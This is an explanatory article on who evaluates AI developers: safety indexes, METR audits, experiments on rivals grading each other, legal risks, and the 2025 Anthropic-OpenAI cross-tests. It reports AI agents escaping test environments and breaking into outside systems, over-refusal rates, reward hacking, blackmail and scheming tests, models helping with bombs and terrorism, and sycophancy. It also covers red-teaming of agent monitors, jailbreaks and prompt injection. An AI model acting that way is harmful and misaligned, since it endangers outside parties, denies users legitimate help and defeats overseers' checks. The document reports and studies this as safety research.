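# Who grades AI developers: independent evaluation, ranking, and why rivals do not grade each other

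## What is graded, and who could do the grading

AI developers are companies that train the advanced AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In independent evaluation, people outside those companies test the models, or examine how the companies handle risk, and publish what they find. The field is young and small. Most public data on model safety still comes from the developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Developers seldom assess one another in public, and existing rankings of developers come from outside groups.

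Who should check these companies became an urgent question in 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been cut off from it, and had got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms. By early December, the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

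### The developers and what they write about themselves

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for nine developers in the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The nine are a fair list of the main developers. Five are American-owned: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI, also called SpaceXAI (Grok). Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

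Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from documents such as system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. These cards can give few details of how the company reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. They sometimes include outside testers' findings as well. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK government institutes and three private laboratories had helped to test its models, and that it reported on their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The company being tested may therefore also decide how much of the outside testers' findings to publish.

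A safety framework is a developer's written policy, covering many models, on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR's *Featured Research*, an index of work by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists an analysis of twelve published frameworks. Their shared components include capability thresholds (levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become due), protection of the trained model's files against theft, and limits on how people can use a released model. Of the nine developers above, the five American ones have published frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers told the other four to publish a full one. The reviewers also found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

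Anyone who grades one of these policies has to say which version they graded, because the companies can rewrite the policies whenever they like. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and by 8 July Anthropic had reached version 3.4.

### Five different acts

People use "evaluation" for at least five activities, which need different evidence and answer different questions.

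**Testing a model** means giving it questions or tasks and studying what it does. Some tests measure abilities, such as hacking, and others check for unwanted behaviour, such as lying. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The findings of such a test cover only the model tested and what the testers chose to examine. For example, in September METR tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and stated that its summary did not assess alignment, which is whether a model's behaviour follows the goals and limits its developer intended.

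**Assessing a company's practices** means examining its staff, procedures and internal systems. In March 2026, METR red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, meaning it attacked those systems to find their gaps. This tested Anthropic's ability to catch a misbehaving agent, which matters whichever model the agent runs on.

**Auditing a claim** means checking a company's claim against a stated standard, using evidence the public does not have. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a nearly pure example. Anthropic had claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its automated tests of autonomy were no longer very informative because the model scored near the top of them, so the company relied mainly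 on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR received the survey questions and other unpublished material. It found that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as under 50%. That answer fits a respondent who sees a 1% chance and one who sees a 49% chance. Five people had at first answered something else, and Anthropic went back to them for clarification. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR raised this and expected Anthropic to correct the wording. In the end METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, on the strength of its own tests and of months of public use without credible reports of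 automated research, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. A test of the model would have missed that. The claim was probably true and the company had not shown it. (Anthropic held a veto over publication of the review, which it did not use.)

**Rating** puts a company on a scale. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts read evidence on nine developers, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and gave each developer letter grades, which the institute averaged. The experts graded against absolute standards, so all nine developers could fail, or all could do well. Anthropic got a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

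**Ranking** only puts the companies in order. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while its grade went only from D to D+, partly because xAI, which had ranked above it, fell from a D to an F. OpenAI stayed in the top three even though its grade dropped from C+ to C. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the companies are. Z.ai placed fifth with a score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud placed sixth with 0.87, a difference too small to read anything into when the scores are averages of seven people's opinions.

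### Model or developer

A model's good result does not show that its developer is careful, as events at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 illustrate. Earlier versions of its framework committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. A few months later, METR published the review described above, in which it agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of the kind in question. A grader would have had no reason to mark the model down, but a grade for the company would have had to take account of its recently withdrawn promise about future models.

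People disagree about how much that withdrawal should count. Anthropic said the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the company's fuller argument that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, since a company that stops alone may fall behind. It also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and that it added Risk Reports, which assess overall risk, whereas a system card covers a single model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, defends the new version and says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The post also concedes that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

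The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were more critical, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges of this sort, which they called moving the goalposts. Yet they gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the best mark of the nine. Both judgements can be fair, because the framework was better than its competitors' but weaker than its predecessor on an important point.

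Company policy matters even when the current model looks safe, because a test covers one model in one setting. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran in the public ChatGPT setup. A tester who had seen only the public product could have missed most of the problem, which arose in agents the company was running internally. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them. Loss of control, he writes, depends partly on whether the developer will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

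A developer's index score also does not certify how safely its individual models perform, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions, and models from a single developer can differ a good deal. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, runs a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The two Google results are for different models on different tests, and Google DeepMind's overall C in the index would not help a customer choose between those models.

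Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so that customers can run and alter the models themselves. The company also objected to Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises this approach, because the customer decides how to deploy the model and which controls to build in. The objection has some merit, but the developer is still responsible for how the model behaves by default. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that anyone hosting such a model wants it to be reasonably aligned by default.

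### The possible graders

AI companies usually grade their own models. Their staff see a model before anyone else does, and they can look at the training data and internal logs. The weakness is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

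The standard remedy is third-party evaluation, by a body that neither built the system nor is buying it. Nonprofits have done much of this work so far. According to TIME, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she felt a neutral organisation should be developing the tests, and founded what became METR. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published by METR, lists most of METR's model tests as partnerships with the developer, though METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access to the models and free use of them. The Future of Life Institute needs less from the companies because it bases its grades largely on public documents. It also sends them a survey, which five of the nine developers completed for the summer edition.

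Commercial auditors are newer to the field. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside the company with some of the access its staff have. Firms that already certify cybersecurity also see a business opportunity. Avani Desai, who runs one of them, Schellman, argues in Fortune that the White House accord has a giant loophole, and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

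Government institutes test models too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, charts how successive models have performed on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. Unlike other evaluators, a government can enforce its assessments. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments.

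The remaining candidates are the developers themselves. A coalition of developers could pool staff and money to run common tests on its members' models, or it could just agree on a taxonomy, a list of categories, without grading anyone. A single rival could also do the grading. It would be among the most technically qualified candidates, since it employs people who build such models and owns the computers to test them on, but it competes for the same customers and would gain from giving a low mark.

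## Why a competitor's grade is rarely given and rarely believed

Anyone who reads a low mark from a rival developer has to guess whether it reflects the test results or the rival's business interest.

### How far a rival's verdict should move a reader

To see how much this doubt matters, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety practice is bad, and then a rival grades it. Honest rivals report what they find, while self-interested ones say "bad" whatever they find. The reader can't tell which sort this rival is, but has a rough idea of how common each sort is.

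Suppose a practice is equally likely to be good or bad, and 80% of graders are self-interested and call it bad either way, while the rest grade it truthfully. The chance that the practice is bad, given a bad grade, is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 56%, only six percentage points higher than before the grade. If 10% of graders are self-interested, the chance is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%.

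Adding more rivals helps less than one might expect. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers, so each has eight rivals. If 80% of graders are self-interested, the chance that all eight rivals are self-interested is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A reader who hears all eight call a practice bad should be 86% sure that it is. The same verdict from a single grader in the more honest group would justify more confidence. Even 86% is too high, because the calculation treats the eight as independent when they all have the same reason to criticize a competitor.

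Only an honest rival would give a competitor a good grade, so readers can believe it completely, but publishing it helps the competitor. Developers therefore have more reason to publish bad grades, which readers discount. That discounting also discourages honest developers, because a company that reports a real fault in a rival's safeguards may shift opinion by only six points and make an enemy.

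The calculation is crude in some ways. A company that always called its rivals unsafe would soon lose credibility, so even a self-interested one would sometimes tell the truth. Two companies could also agree to praise each other, in which case readers should doubt good grades too. Most importantly, readers often have more evidence than the grade itself. If a rival publishes its test questions and the model's answers, and anyone can rerun the test, it matters much less who ran it first. The discount applies most to judgements that outsiders can't check, such as whether a company's safety staff have real authority.

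### Experiments in which competitors marked each other

The 80% and 10% above are made up. To see how people actually behave, experimenters have paid participants to compete and then had them mark each other's work.

In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to exhibitions. In each round, each participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. High-scoring pictures went on display and earned their makers money. Every displayed picture earned a fixed sum in one version of the game, while in the other the successful artists shared the reward, so each earned less when others succeeded.

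The competitive version of the experiment produced more varied and innovative pictures, but also more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Balietti, who describes the experiment and its 144 participants in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, says that some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures that were competing with their own. The team also collected 23,627 ratings from people online who had nothing to gain. Judged by those ratings, the competing reviewers rejected more pictures without raising the quality of the ones they accepted, because they also rejected more of the good ones.

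*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) describes an earlier experiment that measured the bias directly. In groups of eight, 160 students spent 30 minutes addressing and filling envelopes. The students then counted each other's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box. A US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the outcome also counted and rated them all. Everyone earned about a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Some groups also had a $25 prize for the top producer, and in some of those the students' assessments of each other helped decide their pay and who won.

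| How the students were paid | Letter carrier's rating | Other students' rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per envelope, no prize | 11.1 | 11.7 | +0.6 |
| $25 prize, students' marks don't count | 12.3 | 11.3 | −1.0 |
| $25 prize, students' marks count | 9.6 | 7.6 | −2.0 |

*Average number of envelopes per student, adjusted for quality.*

Without a prize, the students were slightly generous, though not by a statistically significant amount. With a prize, they marked each other down even when the marks didn't affect anyone's pay, which Carpenter and colleagues attribute to an emotional response to competition. The gap doubled when the marks did affect pay.

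When the marks mattered, students reported the number of envelopes a rival had completed correctly less than half the time, even though counting envelopes is objective. In nine cases, a student recorded a rival's output as zero. The best workers lost the most, since a rival who was four envelopes ahead typically got credit for a lead of about three. If developers behaved the same way, the company with the best safety practices would have the most to fear from peer grading. Students also produced less when rivals' marks mattered, apparently because they expected unfair treatment.

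*Gender Differences in Performance Evaluations* (Görlitz and Sels, 2025) studied groups of five, which is about the number of frontier AI developers in the United States. Players had three minutes to list unusual uses for a sheet of paper. Each then marked all five lists, including their own, from 0 to 10, and the player with the highest total won 500 Swedish kronor, or about $50. Men gave themselves 8.0 on average and their rivals 3.4, while women gave themselves 6.7 and their rivals 4.5. Students who weren't in the contest later gave the same lists about 5.2. Of the players who should have won on an objective count, only 43% of the men and 29% of the women did.

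Only eight of the 140 players cheated as much as they could, by giving themselves ten and all four rivals zero. Most skewed their marks only slightly in their own favor, so a reader can probably learn a little more from a rival's grade than in the calculation above, where a self-interested grader ignores the evidence altogether.

Görlitz and Sels also tested a remedy by telling half the players that everyone would see an objective creativity score at the end, although it would not affect who won. The gap between men's marks for themselves and their marks for rivals fell from 4.6 points to 2.4, while the women's gap barely changed. This suggests that some people grade more fairly when others can check their marks. The evidence isn't very strong, because the difference between men's and women's responses was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for players' attitudes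 to cheating.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to companies. Developers might grade more fairly than the students, who mostly marked strangers, because a developer would sign its grade, has a reputation to protect and will deal with the same rivals for years. But AI developers compete for billions of dollars, while the students competed for $50 or less. In another laboratory experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments*, people sabotaged each other more when the gap between the winner's and loser's pay was larger.

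### Rules that stop graders from helping themselves

Better rules might fix this. Economists and computer scientists call a selection rule impartial if what you say about others can't affect whether you win, so a grader has no direct reason to lie. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2009) and *Impartial nominations for a prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) work out what these rules can achieve.

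The problem is clearest with two companies. Each says whether it endorses the other, and a fixed rule picks a winner. Suppose they endorse each other and the rule picks company A. Now B withdraws its endorsement. Under an impartial rule, B's statement can't affect whether B wins, so B still loses. A therefore wins with no endorsements, although B has one. Alon and his co-authors proved that this kind of failure can occur in groups of any size if the rule doesn't use chance. Holzman and Moulin found a similar conflict when each person nominates one other. No impartial rule can guarantee both that a person everyone else nominates will win and that a person nobody nominates will lose.

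One method that helps is to split the candidates into two groups at random and have one group choose a winner from the other. Graders can't win, so nobody can vote themselves into first place. But if two of five companies are drawn as graders, there is a 40% chance that the best company is a grader and can't win, and the other three get only two opinions each. These problems shrink in large groups. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) gives a rule that comes close to picking the most popular candidate, provided that candidate gets enough votes. That might suit a scientific academy with hundreds of members, but a developer in a field of nine can get at most eight votes.

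A full ranking raises further difficulties. *Impartial Rank Aggregation* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) studies rules in which each participant ranks everybody but can't affect its own final position by the ranking it submits. With at least four participants, such a rule can allow anyone to finish in any position and ensure that moving up in someone's list never lowers a participant's final position. With at least five, a different rule can guarantee that if everyone submits exactly the same ranking, it becomes the result. But that rule can't guarantee that if everyone puts A above B, A will finish above B. A safety ranking could therefore put Mistral above Google DeepMind when every developer, including Mistral, had said the opposite, and readers would have little reason to believe it.

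Even a perfect impartial rule would leave most of the problem unsolved, because it is designed for graders who care only about their own position. A developer that can't improve its own rank may still win customers if a close competitor's rank falls. Two companies could also trade favourable grades, which is easy to arrange when there are only a handful of developers. Removing a reason to lie also doesn't motivate anyone to spend months on a careful assessment.

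### Retaliation, cost and access

A developer that grades its rivals can expect them to grade it back. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that reviewers return favorable reviews. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, members of six research laboratories at Johns Hopkins University solved problems and reviewed each other's solutions in a game. When reviewing was open, each solution a player accepted raised the chance that others would accept that player's next solution by about 2%. When reviewing was closed, accepting solutions made no difference. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and it concerned rewards for favorable reviews, not punishment for harsh ones. Cooperation was also associated with more accurate reviews, so reciprocity isn't always bad.

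Among the students who filled envelopes, those who expected others to count fairly also undercounted their rivals less. This suggests that fair grading can sustain itself once people trust each other to grade fairly, and that distrust can too. Anonymity protects reviewers in large scientific fields, but it would be hard to arrange among nine developers, since few organisations could do the work and the style of the tests might reveal the grader.

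Cost also discourages developers from grading each other. Suppose a thorough assessment of one model costs $2 million and improves safety by enough to be worth $1 million to each of nine developers. Together they gain $9 million, but a developer that pays for the assessment alone loses $1 million, so it would rather wait for somebody else to do it. The grader also has to take its best testers away from its own models, and if they find a fault, the competitor gets the benefit of fixing it. The grader does learn about the competitor's weaknesses and perhaps gets some good publicity, but these private benefits give it a reason to choose tests that make the competitor look bad. Developers could share the cost, as companies do for other joint research, so money alone need not prevent peer grading.

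Access is harder to solve. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but grading a whole company requires internal evidence, such as the unpublished survey questions and the raw chain of thought that developers gave METR. An OpenAI researcher with the same access to Anthropic would learn what Anthropic's staff think their models can do and how the staff use them. Raw chains of thought could also help a competitor train its own models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets among the legal risks for developers that coordinate the pace of their work, and the same worry applies to any arrangement that lets a rival see internal evidence.

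This means that a rival can do a fair job of testing a released model but can't properly audit the company that made it.

### Legal risks

Two legal risks could stop a developer from grading a competitor. The competitor controls access to its own service, and antitrust law limits what several developers can do together. Advertising and defamation law are mainly reasons to be careful.

American advertising law allows a company to compare its products with a competitor's if the comparison is true and fair. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor that misrepresents its products in "commercial advertising or promotion". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, has encouraged truthful comparisons that name competitors since 1979. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker sued over a scientific article, sponsored by its competitors,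 that compared its product unfavourably with theirs. The appeals court held that conclusions on a disputed scientific question are not false advertising if the article accurately describes its data and methods. The ruling favours a developer that publishes the data and methods behind a comparison over one that only announces a grade.

European rules are tighter. A 2006 EU directive permits comparative advertising if it compares relevant and verifiable features objectively and does not denigrate the competitor. In its marketing, a developer could probably cite a measured rate of successful attacks on a rival's model, but probably not a D it gave the rival for "safety culture".

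Defamation law protects true statements and, in the United States, most opinions that rest on disclosed facts. The loudspeaker maker Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a critical review. It lost in the Supreme Court in 1984 because it had not shown that the magazine knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A competitor might not get the same protection, because a company can win a false-advertising case under the Lanham Act without proving that the other side knew its claim was wrong.

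Terms of use differ between companies and change over time. A ban on using a service to build competing models does not, by itself, ban testing. But a competitor's safety test can look a lot like an attempt to copy the model, because both involve sending it large numbers of unusual questions and saving the answers. The provider can suspend the account before the dispute is settled. Asking for permission solves this, but it gives the company a say in who grades it and how. Developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral, which let others download their models, have much less control over who tests them.

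Antitrust law has caused the most public argument. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, so a violation requires at least two parties. A developer that tests a competitor's public model on its own and publishes the results has not made an agreement with anyone.

Joint grading is riskier. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), an industry association refused to give a gas burner its seal of approval, and utilities in the association would not supply gas to unapproved burners. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Developers who jointly gave an outsider's model a failing grade, then refused to do business with anyone who used it, could expect a similar lawsuit. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) similarly argues that a company that helps set a shared safety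 threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model can be released.

Sharing technical findings is much safer. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could share properly limited information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats this policy as a useful model for AI, but notes that the policy covered information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. On that reasoning, developers could probably share a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. They should be much more careful about discussing an unreleased model or its launch date, and an assessment of a company's safety practices might well have to cover such details.

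Most officials who have spoken about antitrust law and AI safety think that joint safety work needs no special exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety is fine "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". OpenAI seems to agree, at least about its own talks. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need an antitrust waiver for its safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller sets out several existing routes for joint safety work, and he thinks developers have more room for it than the debate implies.

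AI companies did ask for an exemption, but they wanted it to protect a coordinated slowdown in development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A slowdown raises more serious problems than grading because, as Holland & Knight explain, a court could see it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company over an alleged agreement of this kind, though Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* notes that they have not proved their claims in court. The suit does not concern grading, but it may well make company lawyers more nervous about any joint project.

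They also have little official guidance. The National Law Review reports that the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and only began asking for views on new ones in February 2026. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law was clear enough. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would help developers warn each other, but it wouldn't give readers more reason to trust a grade.

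### Why developers might police each other anyway

However, developers have good reason to care how careful their rivals are, because customers and politicians may blame the whole industry when one company has an accident. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei, who runs a competitor, used the incident to argue that the industry's safeguards were inadequate. By December, OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire external auditors.

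The strength of this motive depends on how an accident affects other developers. Suppose an accident at one developer would cost a rival $100 million in new regulation and lost trust, but would also bring the rival $150 million of business from departing customers. The rival would come out ahead, so it has no financial reason to prevent the accident. If the accident were bad enough for governments to ban a whole class of products, the rival would lose far more than it gained. The shared-reputation argument is therefore most convincing for catastrophic risks and weakest for ordinary failures, such as a model leaking customer data, because competitors can advertise that their own models don't have the problem.

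Even a developer that badly wants to prevent a catastrophe might not publish a grade. Announcing that a competitor's model is dangerous could cause the loss of trust that the developer fears. A private warning gives the competitor a chance to fix the problem without alarming anyone, which is one reason nuclear plant operators review each other's plants but keep the results confidential. The reputation that developers share is a better argument for confidential peer review than for public ranking.

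Sincere concern doesn't make a developer's warning about a competitor credible, because a developer that just wants the competitor's customers would also say in public that the competitor is dangerous. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem. He suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI both take in embedded evaluators from independent organisations such as METR, rather than inspect each other.

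## When rivals have tested or criticised each other

In June and early July 2025, more than a year before Amodei made that proposal, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their findings on 27 August.

### The 2025 cross-tests

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Both used the other's public API, the interface developers pay to use, and both relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. All six models are now long out of date, so the results matter mainly as an example of what rivals are willing to publish about each other.

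*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested what the models would try to do if they had the chance to cause harm. A version of Claude invented scenarios and played the user. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model had produced them. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

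When their instructions encouraged misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs or planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models, or better, on most of the tests, but it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

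Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In the worst cases, models went along with a user's apparent delusions, most often GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. In scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for those two models, so their figures aren't comparable with the other models' figures.

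OpenAI (2025) ran four kinds of test. One checked whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for keeping a password secret, and the two Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the operator's rules. Another kind tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini, but on one of the two jailbreak tests, OpenAI's staff reviewed many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by their automatic grader.

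The models differed most on factual questions answered without web search. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The last test was for scheming, such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly at it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, designed 13 scenarios that put a model under pressure to deceive. OpenAI ran each one 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

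Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons, because testers know their own models better and build their tools around them. Anthropic had designed much of its set-up for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using software tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic's tools didn't work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, so it left that model out. It also couldn't run any test that required access to a model's private reasoning.

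OpenAI's scheming test may have been biased in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI had developed almost all of the scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. A company that tests a rival with its own tools can therefore unintentionally favour either itself or the rival.

Unlike many of the students in the experiments, neither company marked its rival down across the board. Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly believable because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain. But the companies had agreed to the exchange and showed each other their results before publication, so each knew that a harsh report might get a harsh reply. A single exchange can't show whether the companies were honest or just polite.

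The companies didn't grade the models overall or rank them. They also didn't review each other's practices, such as how each company decides whether a model is safe to release or who can overrule its safety staff. The tests covered only part of what customers use, since ChatGPT has extra instructions and filters that Anthropic didn't test. The findings also came too late to affect a launch, because all the tested models were already on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August.

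VentureBeat reported that both companies had found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models open to misuse. This oversimplifies the evidence, because Anthropic found that o4-mini, a reasoning model, was also worse than Anthropic's best models at refusing to help with misuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published a second exchange, and no other pair of developers seems to have tried one. OpenAI found the tests in the first exchange "overall straightforward to run" and thought standard tools would make future rounds easier. But Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination needed a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models, and that they expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing the test materials for anyone to run on any model would be easier to scale up.

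### Why capability comparisons are normal

Developers already compare capabilities in much this way. A company launching a model usually publishes its test scores next to those of its competitors. OpenAI's September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra showed a rival ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

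OpenAI had little to gain from hiding that result. Many capability tests are public and have an answer key, so outsiders can rerun them cheaply and would soon catch a false score. The competitor has often published its own score already, so leaving it out of a table would conceal very little. The company that makes the table also chooses which tests go in it, and can accept losing on one if it wins on most of the others. The individual scores are therefore more trustworthy than the overall impression the table gives.

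Safety is harder to compare, partly because developers keep many of their tests to themselves and partly because people disagree about what a good result is. The factual questions that Claude so often refused show the problem. Suppose one model refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another refuses only 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. (These numbers are made up, but OpenAI did find that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on one of its tests.)

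If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses half a point, the cautious model scores 7.5 and the bolder one 22.5. If a wrong answer loses two points, the cautious model scores −15 and the bolder one −45, so the order reverses. Whoever sets the penalty for wrong answers also decides which model ranks higher, and no developer wants a competitor to make that decision.

Some safety results don't have this problem. Nobody wants a model that helps plan a terrorist attack, and Gray Swan's tracker already compares different developers' models on tests such as resistance to prompt injection. A developer could include a rival's scores on such tests in its launch table almost as easily as it includes the rival's capability scores.

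### Employees who criticised a rival

Some of the bluntest criticism of rivals' safety practices has come from individual employees on social media. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had signed a commitment to be open about its models' capabilities and its assessments of their risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

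Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" soon after an earlier version of its chatbot Grok caused a scandal by praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Al-Sibai in Futurism, Barak said he hadn't wanted to comment because he worked at a competitor.

Marks's main complaint was that xAI had published no system card, which anyone could confirm regardless of his motives. He also wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly, but outsiders couldn't check that. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, responded to the general criticism by saying that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The critics' own employers were also open to criticism, since Nolan notes that OpenAI and Google had both released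 models before publishing their system cards.

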